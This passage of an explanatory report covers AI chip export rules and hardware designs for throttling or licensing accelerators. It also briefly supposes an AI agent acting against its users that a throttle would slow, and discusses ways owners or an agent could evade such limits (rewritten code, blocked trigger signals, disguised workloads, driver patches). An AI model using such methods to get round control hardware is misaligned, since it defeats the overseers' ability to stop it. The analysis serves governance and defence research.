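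### The rule of January 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the US would also allow sales of Nvidia's faster H200 to China, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 TB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

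The rule sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth, but a chip below it still needs a licence. Before January, the bureau (BIS) reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. It now considers them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the memory that holds the weights on nearly all accelerators. Chips at or above either limit still face the presumption of refusal.

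For the 70 GB model and one user, a bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s gives a maximum of just under 93 tokens per second. The maximum is 69 for the H200 and 114 for Nvidia's B200, which has about 8 TB/s. BIS evidently based the limits on chips already on sale. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a US import tariff from the same month that identifies the AMD MI325X by a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, at the edge of the export limit.

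BIS wrote the definition to keep vendors from leaving bandwidth uncounted by moving some of the memory off the accelerator and reaching it through a link. Under the rule, all traffic with DRAM counts as memory bandwidth unless the vendor already includes it in the chip's interconnect bandwidth. The applicant must report interconnect bandwidth too, although the rule sets no limit on it.

On-chip memory made of SRAM, a faster and bulkier type, falls outside the definition. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists Groq's first chip with 230 megabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 80 TB/s, about 24 times the H100's. None of that bandwidth would count towards the ceiling. The chip's small capacity limits the problem, since the 70 GB model would need at least 305 chips for the weights alone. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, another maker of SRAM-based chips, both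 had to add external DRAM later. But SRAM chips have since returned for use alongside GPUs. The newer Groq 3 holds about 0.5 GB at roughly 150 TB/s, and Nvidia offers it in racks of 256 to take over decode.

In 2022, BIS relied on the manufacturer's figures for link speed. The rule now requires an independent US laboratory to test samples from every shipment and confirm that arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The applicant must also explain any changes to the chip's specifications since its launch. However, the laboratory doesn't have to try to remove a limit, so a chip with a throttle that is easy to remove could pass if the throttle was on during the test.

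Two other conditions rule out a new China-only chip under this policy. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of its US sales, measured in total TPP. A chip with no US sales would have an export limit of zero, so Nvidia couldn't use this route for another product like the A800 or H20, which it slowed specifically for Chinese buyers.

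Some members of Congress want stricter limits. According to Tom's Hardware, the proposed SAFE CHIPS Act sets thresholds of 4,100 GB/s for memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s for links and 5,000 GB/s for the two combined, in addition to arithmetic thresholds. A House bill summarized by Capitol Releases has nearly the same bandwidth figures. The original H20, at 4,000 GB/s, would fall just below the memory threshold, but the 141 GB version that LMSYS tested would exceed it at about 4,800 GB/s.

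### What each kind of cap would slow

The same distinction applies to capping the speed of chips that a company already owns. The table shows how two caps would affect an ordinary H100 running the 70 GB model. One lowers the chip's arithmetic speed to the H20's level, and the other halves its memory bandwidth. The figures are upper bounds on speed and leave out the cache.

| | Time to read an 8,000-token prompt | Decode, one answer | Decode, 100 answers in total |
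|---|---|---|---|
| H100 without a cap | 0.6 s | 48 tokens/s | 4,800 tokens/s |
| Arithmetic cut to 15% | 3.8 s | 48 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
| Memory bandwidth cut to 50% | 0.6 s | 24 tokens/s | 2,400 tokens/s |

Unless the batch is large, the arithmetic cap delays the first word of the answer but doesn't slow the rest, while the bandwidth cap slows only the rest. With a large batch, both caps slow the words after the first, and longer conversations would shift more of that slowdown to the bandwidth cap.

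Simulations show the same broad pattern. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, cut the memory bandwidth of a simulated H100 by a quarter and found that prefill took only 8% longer. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) found that slowing the memory clock of a simulated A100 hurt decode more than slowing any other clock they tested.

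Ma and Patterson point out that training resembles prefill, because the chip processes all the tokens of a text at the same time. A bandwidth cap would therefore slow ordinary training less than an arithmetic cap would. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model learns from answers it generates itself through decode.

Owners can also soften a bandwidth cap with software, most simply by storing the weights in fewer bits. Going from 8 to 4 bits would halve the weights to 35 GB, which would fully make up for the halved bandwidth in the one-answer column if the model still worked well enough. The chip doesn't need circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The H20 has none, so the LMSYS engineers stored the experts' weights in 4 bits and did the calculations in 8.

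The other method is to guess tokens ahead and then check the guesses. The LMSYS engineers cut the time per token for a single answer by about three quarters by improving how their system did this. The checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and an H100 with halved memory bandwidth would have plenty of it. A bandwidth cap would therefore limit answering speed more reliably if a regulator combined it with an arithmetic cap low enough to leave little idle capacity for checking guesses.

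A company with several types of chip could also run each phase on the chips whose caps slow it least. Many operators already separate the phases for efficiency. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes an earlier system, Splitwise, that can use H100s for prefill and H200s for decode. If a law capped only the memory bandwidth of new accelerators, a company could run prefill on them at nearly full speed and decode on older, uncapped ones.

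## 2025–2026: Slowing only AI work, or slowing everything

A cap on arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth slows every program on the chip. A university that trains neural networks and simulates the climate on the same accelerators would lose speed in both. The vendor could instead use workload detection, as Nvidia did against cryptocurrency miners, to slow the chip only when it runs AI.

However, as with mining, an owner who learns what triggers the detector can disguise a program to evade it. The detector can also misclassify a simulation as AI and slow it unnecessarily. A workload-agnostic limit avoids both problems because it treats all programs equally.

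The benefit of detecting AI work depends on who uses the chip. In a data centre that runs only AI, slowing everything doesn't affect any other users. But most people who buy a gaming card want it for games, and a vendor would have trouble selling one that slowed games too.

### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia had to slow AI work on the RTX 5090D, a gaming card it prepared for China in January 2025. HotHardware noticed that Nvidia's product page listed the card at 2,375 AI TOPS (trillions of AI operations per second), 29% below the RTX 5090's 3,352.

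The export rule explains the size of the cut. Nvidia's figure is for 4-bit numbers and counts a shortcut that skips zeros, which doubles the nominal rate. Without the shortcut, the card's TPP, the rule's measure of arithmetic, is

$$\frac{2{,}375}{2} \times 4 = 4{,}750$$

The same calculation gives 6,704 for the RTX 5090. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* also reported a TPP of 4,750 for the RTX 5090D, 50 below the limit.

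It is less clear how Nvidia made the cut. Before the launch, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* cited a leak that the 5090 and 5090 D would have identical hardware, and predicted that Nvidia would detect AI software much as it had detected mining. The post on the Chiphell forum seemed to confirm this. According to Tom's Hardware, the user reported that the card locked itself after three seconds of AI or mining work and couldn't work with a second card. That post is the only source for a lock on AI work.

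The English-language reports interpreted the post in different ways. HotHardware, working from a Google translation, inferred that the lock limited the card's power and probably its clock speed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090D for China has restricted AI, crypto-mining performance* suggested either a lower clock speed or some other throttle in the card's software. Tom's Hardware added that the lock apparently didn't affect generative AI, which would be odd if its purpose was to restrict AI.

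A three-second lock also wouldn't have helped Nvidia meet the export rule. TPP is based on a chip's peak rate, which a card would reach before the lock slowed it down, so Nvidia needed a lower peak for every program.

Nvidia could have done that without detecting which programs were doing AI work. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper about training a small language model on ordinary RTX 5090s for under $5,090, reports that Nvidia artificially holds the card's Tensor Cores to half their peak speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision. Like the slow multiply-add instruction on the CMP 170HX mining card, this limit affects one operation in any program that uses it. AI training uses that operation heavily, but games presumably don't. Nvidia may have slowed the RTX 5090D's Tensor Cores in a similar way, but it hasn't confirmed this.

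Limits of this kind don't necessarily deter AI developers. *Puro-2B* compared the RTX 5090 with data-centre GPUs and still found it the better value for its small model. It reported reaching about 73% of peak speed, but it adjusted that peak for the precision of each operation, so the figure doesn't mean that the withheld speed was recovered.

Tests of retail RTX 5090Ds support only some of the early claims. RenderJuice's *RTX 5090 vs RTX 5090 D for Blender* lists scores of 15,017 and 14,931 for the two cards in the 3D graphics program Blender, a difference of 0.6%. Rendering keeps a card busy for much longer than three seconds, so heavy use alone evidently didn't trigger a lock.

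The evidence on AI work is thinner. Nvidia later released a second version, the RTX 5090D V2, with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Wccftech's *China Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks* reports that the Chinese publication Expreview ran AI tests on both versions and found the V2 up to 10% slower. That comparison doesn't measure how much slower either card is than the ordinary RTX 5090. No retail review seems to have confirmed the three-second lock, and nobody seems to have announced a way around it. Testers may also have had little time with the card. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #RTX 5090* relayed a post saying that Nvidia had cancelled undelivered orders and would supply no RTX 5090D chips in the second quarter of 2025.

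The V2 also shows that a limit that doesn't distinguish between workloads can slow down users it isn't aimed at. The smaller memory made almost no difference to games, but it slowed some productivity programs by up to 25%, more than it slowed any of the AI tests.

The reported ban on using two cards together could have mattered more for AI than the 29% cut, because a large model doesn't fit on one card. The ban also seems to be unconfirmed on retail cards. The forum user said the lock was in the "bottom layer of the Linux system". If that meant the driver's open-source kernel modules, any owner could delete it.

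The ordinary RTX 5090 has a milder restriction of this type. Nvidia's standard driver doesn't allow direct transfers between two cards, so they exchange data through the host computer's memory. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a post on the forum of the model-serving program vLLM, describes how its author patched the open-source part of the driver to allow direct transfers. A language model split across the two cards ran about 2.7% faster on average, but the author ran each test only once, so the gain may be partly chance. A stricter lock could stop a card from working whenever the driver detects another in the same computer. The owner could then put each card in its own computer and connect them over a network, though the cards would work together more slowly.

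### Recognizing AI work from power and network data

Nvidia's mining limiter checked for signs of one algorithm. AI programs are more varied, so researchers have tried to recognize AI work by the load it puts on the hardware. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used measurements of the whole cluster, such as power draw and network traffic, and of single machines, such as how busy the accelerator's cores and memory were.

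The data came from users who had no reason to disguise their jobs. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested how accurate such classifiers remain when an owner deliberately disguises AI work as something else. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers. The 95% figure is for training, and limiting how fast finished models answer would require a classifier that recognizes decode, the stage in which a model generates its output, which puts a very different load on the chip.

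Ansari also mentions a signal proposed by researchers at RAND, a US research organization. They suggest measuring what share of a program's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, which make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. An owner could lower that share by adding useless instructions of other kinds. The added instructions would slow training, because the chip is already busy. They would probably slow decode for a few users only slightly, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

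Power draw is harder to fake but less specific to AI. According to Ansari, the large language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day in training, or a steady 150 kilowatts. Climate models, molecular simulations and financial models can also draw a lot of power for days, and no published study has measured how often a power-based detector would mistake them for AI.

Such errors matter most where AI is a small part of the work. Suppose a computing centre runs 100,000 jobs a year and 2% of them are AI training. Its detector catches 95% of the AI jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then slows 1,900 AI jobs and 4,900 other jobs, so nearly three quarters of the users it slows have done nothing that the limit covers. In general, if a share $p$ of the jobs are AI, and the detector flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the proportion of slowed jobs that really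 are AI is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

| AI share of all jobs | AI jobs slowed | AI jobs missed | Other jobs slowed | AI share of slowed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,900 | 100 | 4,900 | 28% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 80% | 76,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The detector works best in the last row, but it is least needed there because a limit on everything would affect few other users. At the centre with 2% AI, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for nine out of ten slowed jobs to be AI.

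A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many AI jobs a detector misses or how many other jobs it flags. At the same centre, a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. A regulator would need both error rates, measured on the mix of programs a particular site runs.

A throttle that checks continuously has a further problem. If it checks a ten-hour simulation once a minute, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

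$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\%$$

The designer could require several alarms in a row before the chip slows down. That would protect the simulation, but it would also let AI programs stay just below the threshold, as the mining program NBMiner did.

### Slowing the parts of the chip that language models use most

A third possibility is to slow a part of the chip that AI programs depend on and many others don't. Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, published detailed designs for this in July 2026. The chip would run AI at full speed until something went wrong, such as an AI agent starting to act against its users. An outside signal would then slow the chip within moments. The mechanism itself doesn't detect AI, so it has no classifier to fool.

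The designs act on two kinds of memory inside the chip. The L2 cache is a fast store that all the processing blocks share, and it keeps copies of data from the much larger main memory. Each block also has its own small store, called shared memory, for the data it is working on.

The first mechanism reduces the usable size of the cache. The simulated cache has many groups of 16 places, and each piece of data can go into only one group. When the throttle is on, a mask closes some places to new data. Data already in a closed place stays readable until the chip replaces it, which simplifies the design but delays the full effect.

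The second slows the cache's responses by holding each request for a set number of clock cycles before passing it on. The third lowers the cache's bandwidth by limiting how often each part of the cache can send data back. A counter issues one credit every few cycles, and the cache can't send a response without one.

The fourth mechanism limits access to shared memory, which has 32 banks that can normally all serve a request in the same cycle. The throttle groups the banks and lets only one bank per group respond at a time. At the strongest setting, four banks can respond per cycle.

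All four need very little new circuitry, which Ma and Forzani measure in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The table gives their estimates and the slowdown they found when they cut each resource to an eighth of its normal value, or made the cache's response time eight times as long.

| Mechanism | Extra flip-flops | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 5,120 | 80% | 3% |
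| Longer cache response time | 10,680 | 3% | 80% |
| Lower cache bandwidth | 10,400 | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses | 0 | 63% | 17% |

Even 10,680 flip-flops would require only a few hundred thousand transistors on a chip with tens of billions.

The first two rows are nearly opposite because prefill and decode use the cache differently. Prefill uses the same data many times, so a large cache avoids repeated fetches from main memory. A slower response hardly matters because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits. Decode uses each weight only briefly, so it gains little from a large cache. It also has little arithmetic to do while it waits for data, so a slower response directly reduces its speed.

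A regulator could therefore slow the reading of prompts and the writing of answers separately. Which mechanism has the most effect depends on how many tokens the chip processes at once. When Ma and Forzani varied that number from 128 to 4,096, the longer response time slowed small batches most and the other three mechanisms slowed large ones most, with the crossover between about 512 and 1,024. An operator facing only the longer response time could avoid some of the slowdown by handling more users at once.

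Lowering clock speeds also worked but was less selective. Running the on-chip network's clock at an eighth of its normal speed cut prefill speed by 87% and decode speed by 59%, because all data on the chip has to cross that network. Ma and Forzani set clock changes aside because they affect too many other programs.

The chip can change settings in a single clock cycle, but the effect may take longer to appear. Reducing shared-memory accesses brought prefill to a new steady speed within about 5,000 cycles. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, because old data first had to leave the part being shut off. Ma and Forzani give this time as about 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error, but either would be fast enough to interrupt a running model.

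All of these results come from a simulated A100, and nobody has built a chip with the mechanisms. Ma and Forzani expect the pattern to hold on newer GPUs because they have the same kinds of memory, but the exact losses could change. To estimate the effect on whole models, they added up the simulated times of the most important calculations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Mixtral, and found the same pattern in all three.

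They also assume that the attacker can't alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access to it, and that software can't reach the throttle's settings. Those assumptions suit their main concern, an AI agent with wide control over the computer it runs on, but leave out much of what a determined owner might try.

The design also depends on a trigger, which Ma and Forzani leave to others. One option is a classifier on the chip that recognizes dangerous behaviour by the model, but this would need progress in understanding what goes on inside models. The other is a signed message from a trusted authority. The chip's owner couldn't forge the signature but might be able to block the message and keep the chip at full speed. A permanent speed limit set at the factory would avoid this problem because it would need no message.

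### Would rewritten code recover the speed?

Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting programs would recover little of the speed lost to the throttle, because the restricted part of the chip would still limit them. They also note that the highly optimized programs in their simulations already divide their work to suit the hardware. They didn't test their claim by rewriting the programs for the throttled chip, and there are reasons to doubt it.

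In prefill, the chip multiplies large tables of numbers in square tiles, and each of the A100's 108 processing blocks can work on its own tile. For each small step of the calculation, a block needs one 8-kilobyte strip of data from each of the two tables. If the 108 tiles form a 9-by-12 rectangle, blocks in the same row or column share a strip, so together they need only 21 different strips, or about 170 kilobytes. An eighth of the A100's cache is 5 megabytes, roughly 30 times as much.

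Real programs need more room than that, because the blocks don't stay exactly in step and data can't go into just any free place in the cache. Still, the calculation suggests that an engineer might recover a good part of the 80% by reordering the work to suit the small cache.

The longer response time may also be easier to get around than the simulation suggests. A program can order data well before it needs it. The amount that must be on its way at any moment is

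$$\text{data in transit} = \text{bandwidth} \times \text{waiting time}$$

The longest added delay in the design is 1,600 cycles, or about 1.1 microseconds. To keep reading at 2,000 gigabytes per second despite this delay, a program must keep about 2.3 megabytes more data in transit, or 21 kilobytes for each processing block. Each block on an A100 has up to 164 kilobytes of shared memory to hold this data.

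One of the study's own results also supports this. Attention, the part of decode that reads the key-value cache, was far less sensitive to the longer response time than the calculations with the model's weights. Attention took up only a small share of the total time in the study's tests, where conversations averaged about 2,000 tokens. Its share grows in longer conversations, so the mechanism would slow decode less.

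The simulated decode program may also have been unusually easy to slow by adding delay. When Ma and Forzani cut the main memory's bandwidth to an eighth, decode lost only 51% of its speed. A program limited only by bandwidth would have lost 87.5%. The decode program therefore can't have been using much more than a quarter of the available bandwidth before the cut. A better program would have requested more data in advance.

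Whether requesting data ahead of time would work depends on how the circuit handles waiting requests. The estimate of 10,680 flip-flops includes storage for one waiting request in each of the cache's 40 parts. If a second request can't enter until the first has left, the throttle also limits how much data a program can request, and rewriting the program won't help much. In that case, though, prefill would presumably slow down by far more than 3%, because it also sends a great many requests.

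If each part had room for 100 waiting requests, the mechanism could slow decode while leaving prefill mostly alone. This would need about a million flip-flops, still a tiny fraction of the chip, but it would make the throttle easier to evade by rewriting code.

The effect of a limit also depends on how long it lasts. In the emergency Ma and Forzani consider, an AI agent would have to rewrite its programs while running on a slowed chip. Under a permanent legal limit, a company's engineers would have months to adapt, as DeepSeek's engineers did when they trained on H800s with slower links. The 80% losses are better read as the immediate effect on existing software than as the lasting effect of a permanent limit.

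### Which other programs would slow down

To test whether their mechanisms also slowed other work, Ma and Forzani ran six scientific computing, graphics and data conversion programs from CUDA Samples, Nvidia's collection of short example programs. Most slowed far less than the language-model calculations. The main exception was FDTD3d, a three-dimensional physics calculation, which slowed a lot when the throttle limited access to shared memory. For comparison, they also switched off some of the chip's processing blocks, which slowed nearly every program.

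Six short examples with default settings can't represent everything people run on accelerators. The throttles respond to how a program uses memory, so they would affect any program that uses it the way a language model does. Much of quantum chemistry consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a smaller cache should slow that work much as it slows prefill. Searching a large network, such as a road map, involves many small reads that depend on one another, so a longer memory response time would probably slow it even more than it slows decode.

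A limit on both prefill and decode would probably need two of the mechanisms at once, since none of the four slowed both by more than a fifth. Ma and Forzani tested pairs of mechanisms on language-model calculations. Most pairs reduced speed by less than the two separate losses would suggest, because one bottleneck masked the other. A few reduced it by more, such as a smaller cache combined with slower main memory in prefill. Ma and Forzani tested the six other programs with only one mechanism at a time, so the effect of a combined limit on scientific work remains unknown.

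## 2024–2026: Designs for limits built into AI chips

A throttle like those in the Princeton study needs something to switch it on. Since 2024, researchers have published several designs in which the chip counts its own work and stops once it has done as much as a regulator allowed.

| Design | What it counts | What grants permission | When permission runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Clock cycles | A signed licence for one chip | The chip halts |
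| Embedded off-switches | Operations in each of thousands of small circuits | A signed reply to a random number from each circuit | The circuits stop the logic they control |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | Whatever the agreed rules require | Rules in signed firmware, sometimes with a licence | A second processor blocks or slows the chip |
| FLOP caps | Operations that went into a model | A threshold set by a regulator or treaty body | The training run halts |

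These designs mainly limit how much a chip computes in total. To limit its speed as well, a regulator would have to grant small allowances and renew them often.

### Offline licensing in firmware

The design in James Petrie's 2024 paper *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* could arrive soonest, because a firmware update could add it to chips already in use. It uses licences, which are small signed files that each identify one chip, carry a serial number and state how many clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example licence grants $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last just over eight days at 1.4 billion cycles per second, roughly the A100's speed.

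When the chip starts, its firmware looks for an unused licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and whether the licence's serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used. If these checks pass, the firmware records the serial number, adds the licence's clock cycles to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down with every clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts until it gets another valid licence. Turning off the power cancels any unused cycles, because saving them safely would require memory that the owner can't rewrite.

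The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can send the regulator a list of chip identities, for example by email, and load the licences by hand. Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of program. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

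He chose clock cycles because every chip can count them and they approximate running time. But they are a poor measure of useful work. If the meter counted core clock cycles, an operator could lock the clock at about 40% of its highest setting, as Ma and colleagues did on an H200. Each licence would then last 2.5 times as long, with little loss of speed in most decoding of short answers. Counting the ticks of a fixed-speed clock would prevent this.

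The record of used licences is another weak point. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use a licence, and then restore the old copy so that the licence looks unused. One-way fuses would prevent this, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, a chip that stays in service for five years could get a new licence only every 18 days, which is far too seldom for a speed limit. The chip could instead send the regulator fresh random data with each licence request, so that an old licence would never match a new request.

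Owners could also stockpile licences to keep their chips running after a regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could grant a new licence only after the chip sends a signed report that it has used the previous one. Existing owners would need a reason to install the update, and Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips.

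### Thousands of off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the licence check into the chip's circuits, because a single flaw in a firmware check could unlock the whole chip.

Each of these "security blocks" controls a piece of logic that the chip needs for correct results, such as part of an adder or a switch that routes data. The block has its own counter, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. To request a licence, the block generates a random number called a nonce, which the owner passes to the regulator. The regulator returns a signed licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, raises its counter by a set amount. Each allowed operation lowers the counter by one, and the logic stops working when the counter reaches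 zero.

The chip needs regular permission to stay on because a regulator can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. If the owner cuts off all communication, the permission expires and the chip turns off.

The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is a signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

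$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^9} = 0.5\%$$

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget, because the makers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to add circuits that protect against physical attacks. But even blocks four times as large would use only 2% of the chip's transistors. Layout may be a bigger problem than area. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical design and that a flaw in them could stop a chip that has permission to run.

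The counters would make it hard to set an exact limit on computation. A block in an adder counts additions, while a block in a switch counts packets of data, so different programs would use up the blocks' allowances at different rates. The first block to run out could spoil the whole calculation. A regulator also couldn't halve a chip's speed by licensing half the blocks, because a chip with missing additions would give wrong answers rather than run slower. The design is better suited to turning a chip on or off.

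### A second processor that watches the first

A regulator might want a more detailed rule, such as a limit on how much computation goes into one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the accelerator and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the instructions and data passing in either direction. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator.

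The guarantee processor can issue signed statements about what the accelerator has done, which an owner might show to an inspector, or it can enforce rules by blocking the accelerator. Changing the rules requires a firmware update signed by an agreed group, such as a majority of the governments in a treaty. The processor can also block the accelerator if the owner goes too long, for example three months, without installing an update.

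To enforce a limit on computation, the guarantee processor needs a trustworthy count of the accelerator's operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses several sources for this count, including the performance counters and power readings that current accelerators provide.

In the method that Petrie and Aarne most want to develop, the software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two particular tables of numbers. The guarantee processor then recalculates a random part of the result to check the claim. They would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip. They estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of records per second, or a gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000, so the guarantee processors would have to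 divide and summarize the records among themselves.

How much the guarantee processor can see depends on where it sits. Closer to the arithmetic units, it sees more of the work but has to handle much more traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much computing power it would take to encrypt the data at three points on an H100:

| Where the data passes | Traffic | Computing power needed, as a share of the H100's |
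|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | about 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink, between chips in a server | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| The connection to the host computer | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Another option is to build the guarantee processor into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards handle up to 100 GB/s and often include encryption circuits and programmable processors. An operator can replace the card without changing the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising part for an outside group to modify, although large cloud companies have their own network hardware, which might be costly to replace.

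A network card is a good place to monitor training that spans many servers, because the servers constantly exchange data. But when a finished model fits inside one server or one rack of linked chips, only prompts and answers need to pass through the card, so it couldn't limit how fast the chips read the model's weights from memory. It could delay answers to cap the tokens per second that leave the rack. But if an AI agent did most of its reasoning inside the rack, most of its tokens would never reach the card.

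### FLOP caps

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use this kind of hardware to impose a hard cap on the floating-point operations used to train a model. As a training run approached the cap, the chips would halt it. A separate counter on each chip isn't enough, because a developer could divide one large run into many small ones that each stay below the cap.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count operations across chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of every chip whose work has influenced the data it holds, with an operation count for each. When one chip sends data to another, it sends the log too. The receiver adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher count.

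Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as ordinary data. An auditor could check incoming data to prevent this, or the hardware could accept large amounts of data only after a delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a cap of $10^{26}$ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to complete a run of $10^{27}$ operations in ten pieces.

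None of this limits how fast the finished model answers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also considered using memory and interconnect speeds as thresholds, but judged them too complex and variable to be a clear trigger. That makes sense for training, but a cap on operations doesn't cover memory bandwidth, which decode depends on.

### When an allowance becomes a speed limit

Suppose the law allows a chip with a peak rate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s to run at half speed, and the regulator enforces this with a daily allowance. At full speed the chip could perform

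$$10^{15} \times 86{,}400 = 8.64 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations per day}$$

The daily allowance is half of what the chip could do in a day at full speed, or $4.32 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The chip can use it by running at half speed all day or at full speed for twelve hours. If it uses the last twelve hours of one day and the first twelve of the next, it runs at full speed for 24 hours without a break. Anyone who uses the chip during those hours gets answers as fast as if there were no limit.

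If the regulator allows a share $r$ of the peak and renews the allowance after each period $T$, the chip can run at full speed for $rT$ in each period, and for up to $2rT$ without a break across two periods. A shorter period therefore brings the allowance closer to a true speed limit. The last column of the table shows how long the chip would take to read an 8,000-token prompt with a model of 70 billion weights if it began with a fresh allowance and worked at its peak rate. Reading the prompt takes 1,120 trillion operations.

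| Allowance period | Operations allowed | Full speed per period | Time to read the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $4.32 \times 10^{19}$ | 12 hours | 1.1 seconds |
| 1 hour | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 30 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| 1 minute | $3 \times 10^{16}$ | 30 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 1 second | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | half a second | 2.1 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | half a millisecond | 2.2 seconds |

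The user notices the limit only when the chip's permission to run lasts about as long as the task or less. If permission lasts a minute or more, the chip can finish the prompt before it expires.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the period. An H100 running this model for a single user performs about 6.7 trillion operations per second during decode. At that rate, it would take 75 days to use up the one-day allowance in the example, so an allowance measured in operations wouldn't slow it. An allowance of half a day's clock cycles would stop the same chip after twelve hours at its normal clock speed.

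### What frequent renewals cost

Every renewal needs a signed licence. In one calculation for embedded off-switches, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second. Hourly renewals would require 280,000 licences per second, and renewals every second would require a billion per second. Issuing one licence per chip instead of one per block would require a thousand times fewer.

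Short allowances also leave little time to fix a broken connection. If an allowance lasted one minute, a two-minute network failure would stop every chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an operator who loses the network has time to restore it or to carry the nonces and licences on a storage device.

Training is especially vulnerable to failed licence renewals because the chips have to wait for one another. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips and each renewal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Failures would interrupt the run about once every 100 days with daily renewals, about once every four days with hourly renewals, and about 14 times a day with renewals every minute. The operator could request licences early to leave time for a second attempt, but each chip would then hold spare permission and could run at full speed for longer.

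Some operators also keep their data centres disconnected from outside networks for security. For frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that licences can come in without letting secrets out. This wouldn't be enough for the embedded off-switches, because their nonces have to be sent out of the data centre before the licences can come back.

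A chip could avoid most of this communication by refilling its own allowance. A monthly licence could specify a speed, and a circuit on the chip could then add a small amount to the allowance every millisecond. This would enforce a true speed limit with one message a month. One of the throttles in the Princeton study already issues credits in a similar way.

Petrie's two licensing designs don't include such a refill, but a guarantee processor could provide one because FlexHEG calls for accurate timekeeping. The clock would then need protection. Overclockers replaced the reference signal on an RTX 5090D, which would have made a refill timed by that signal 6.3% faster. Petrie and Aarne point out that if a meter only counts cycles, an operator could leave chips idle to save up permission for later. They suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this.

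### Stopping or slowing at the end of an allowance

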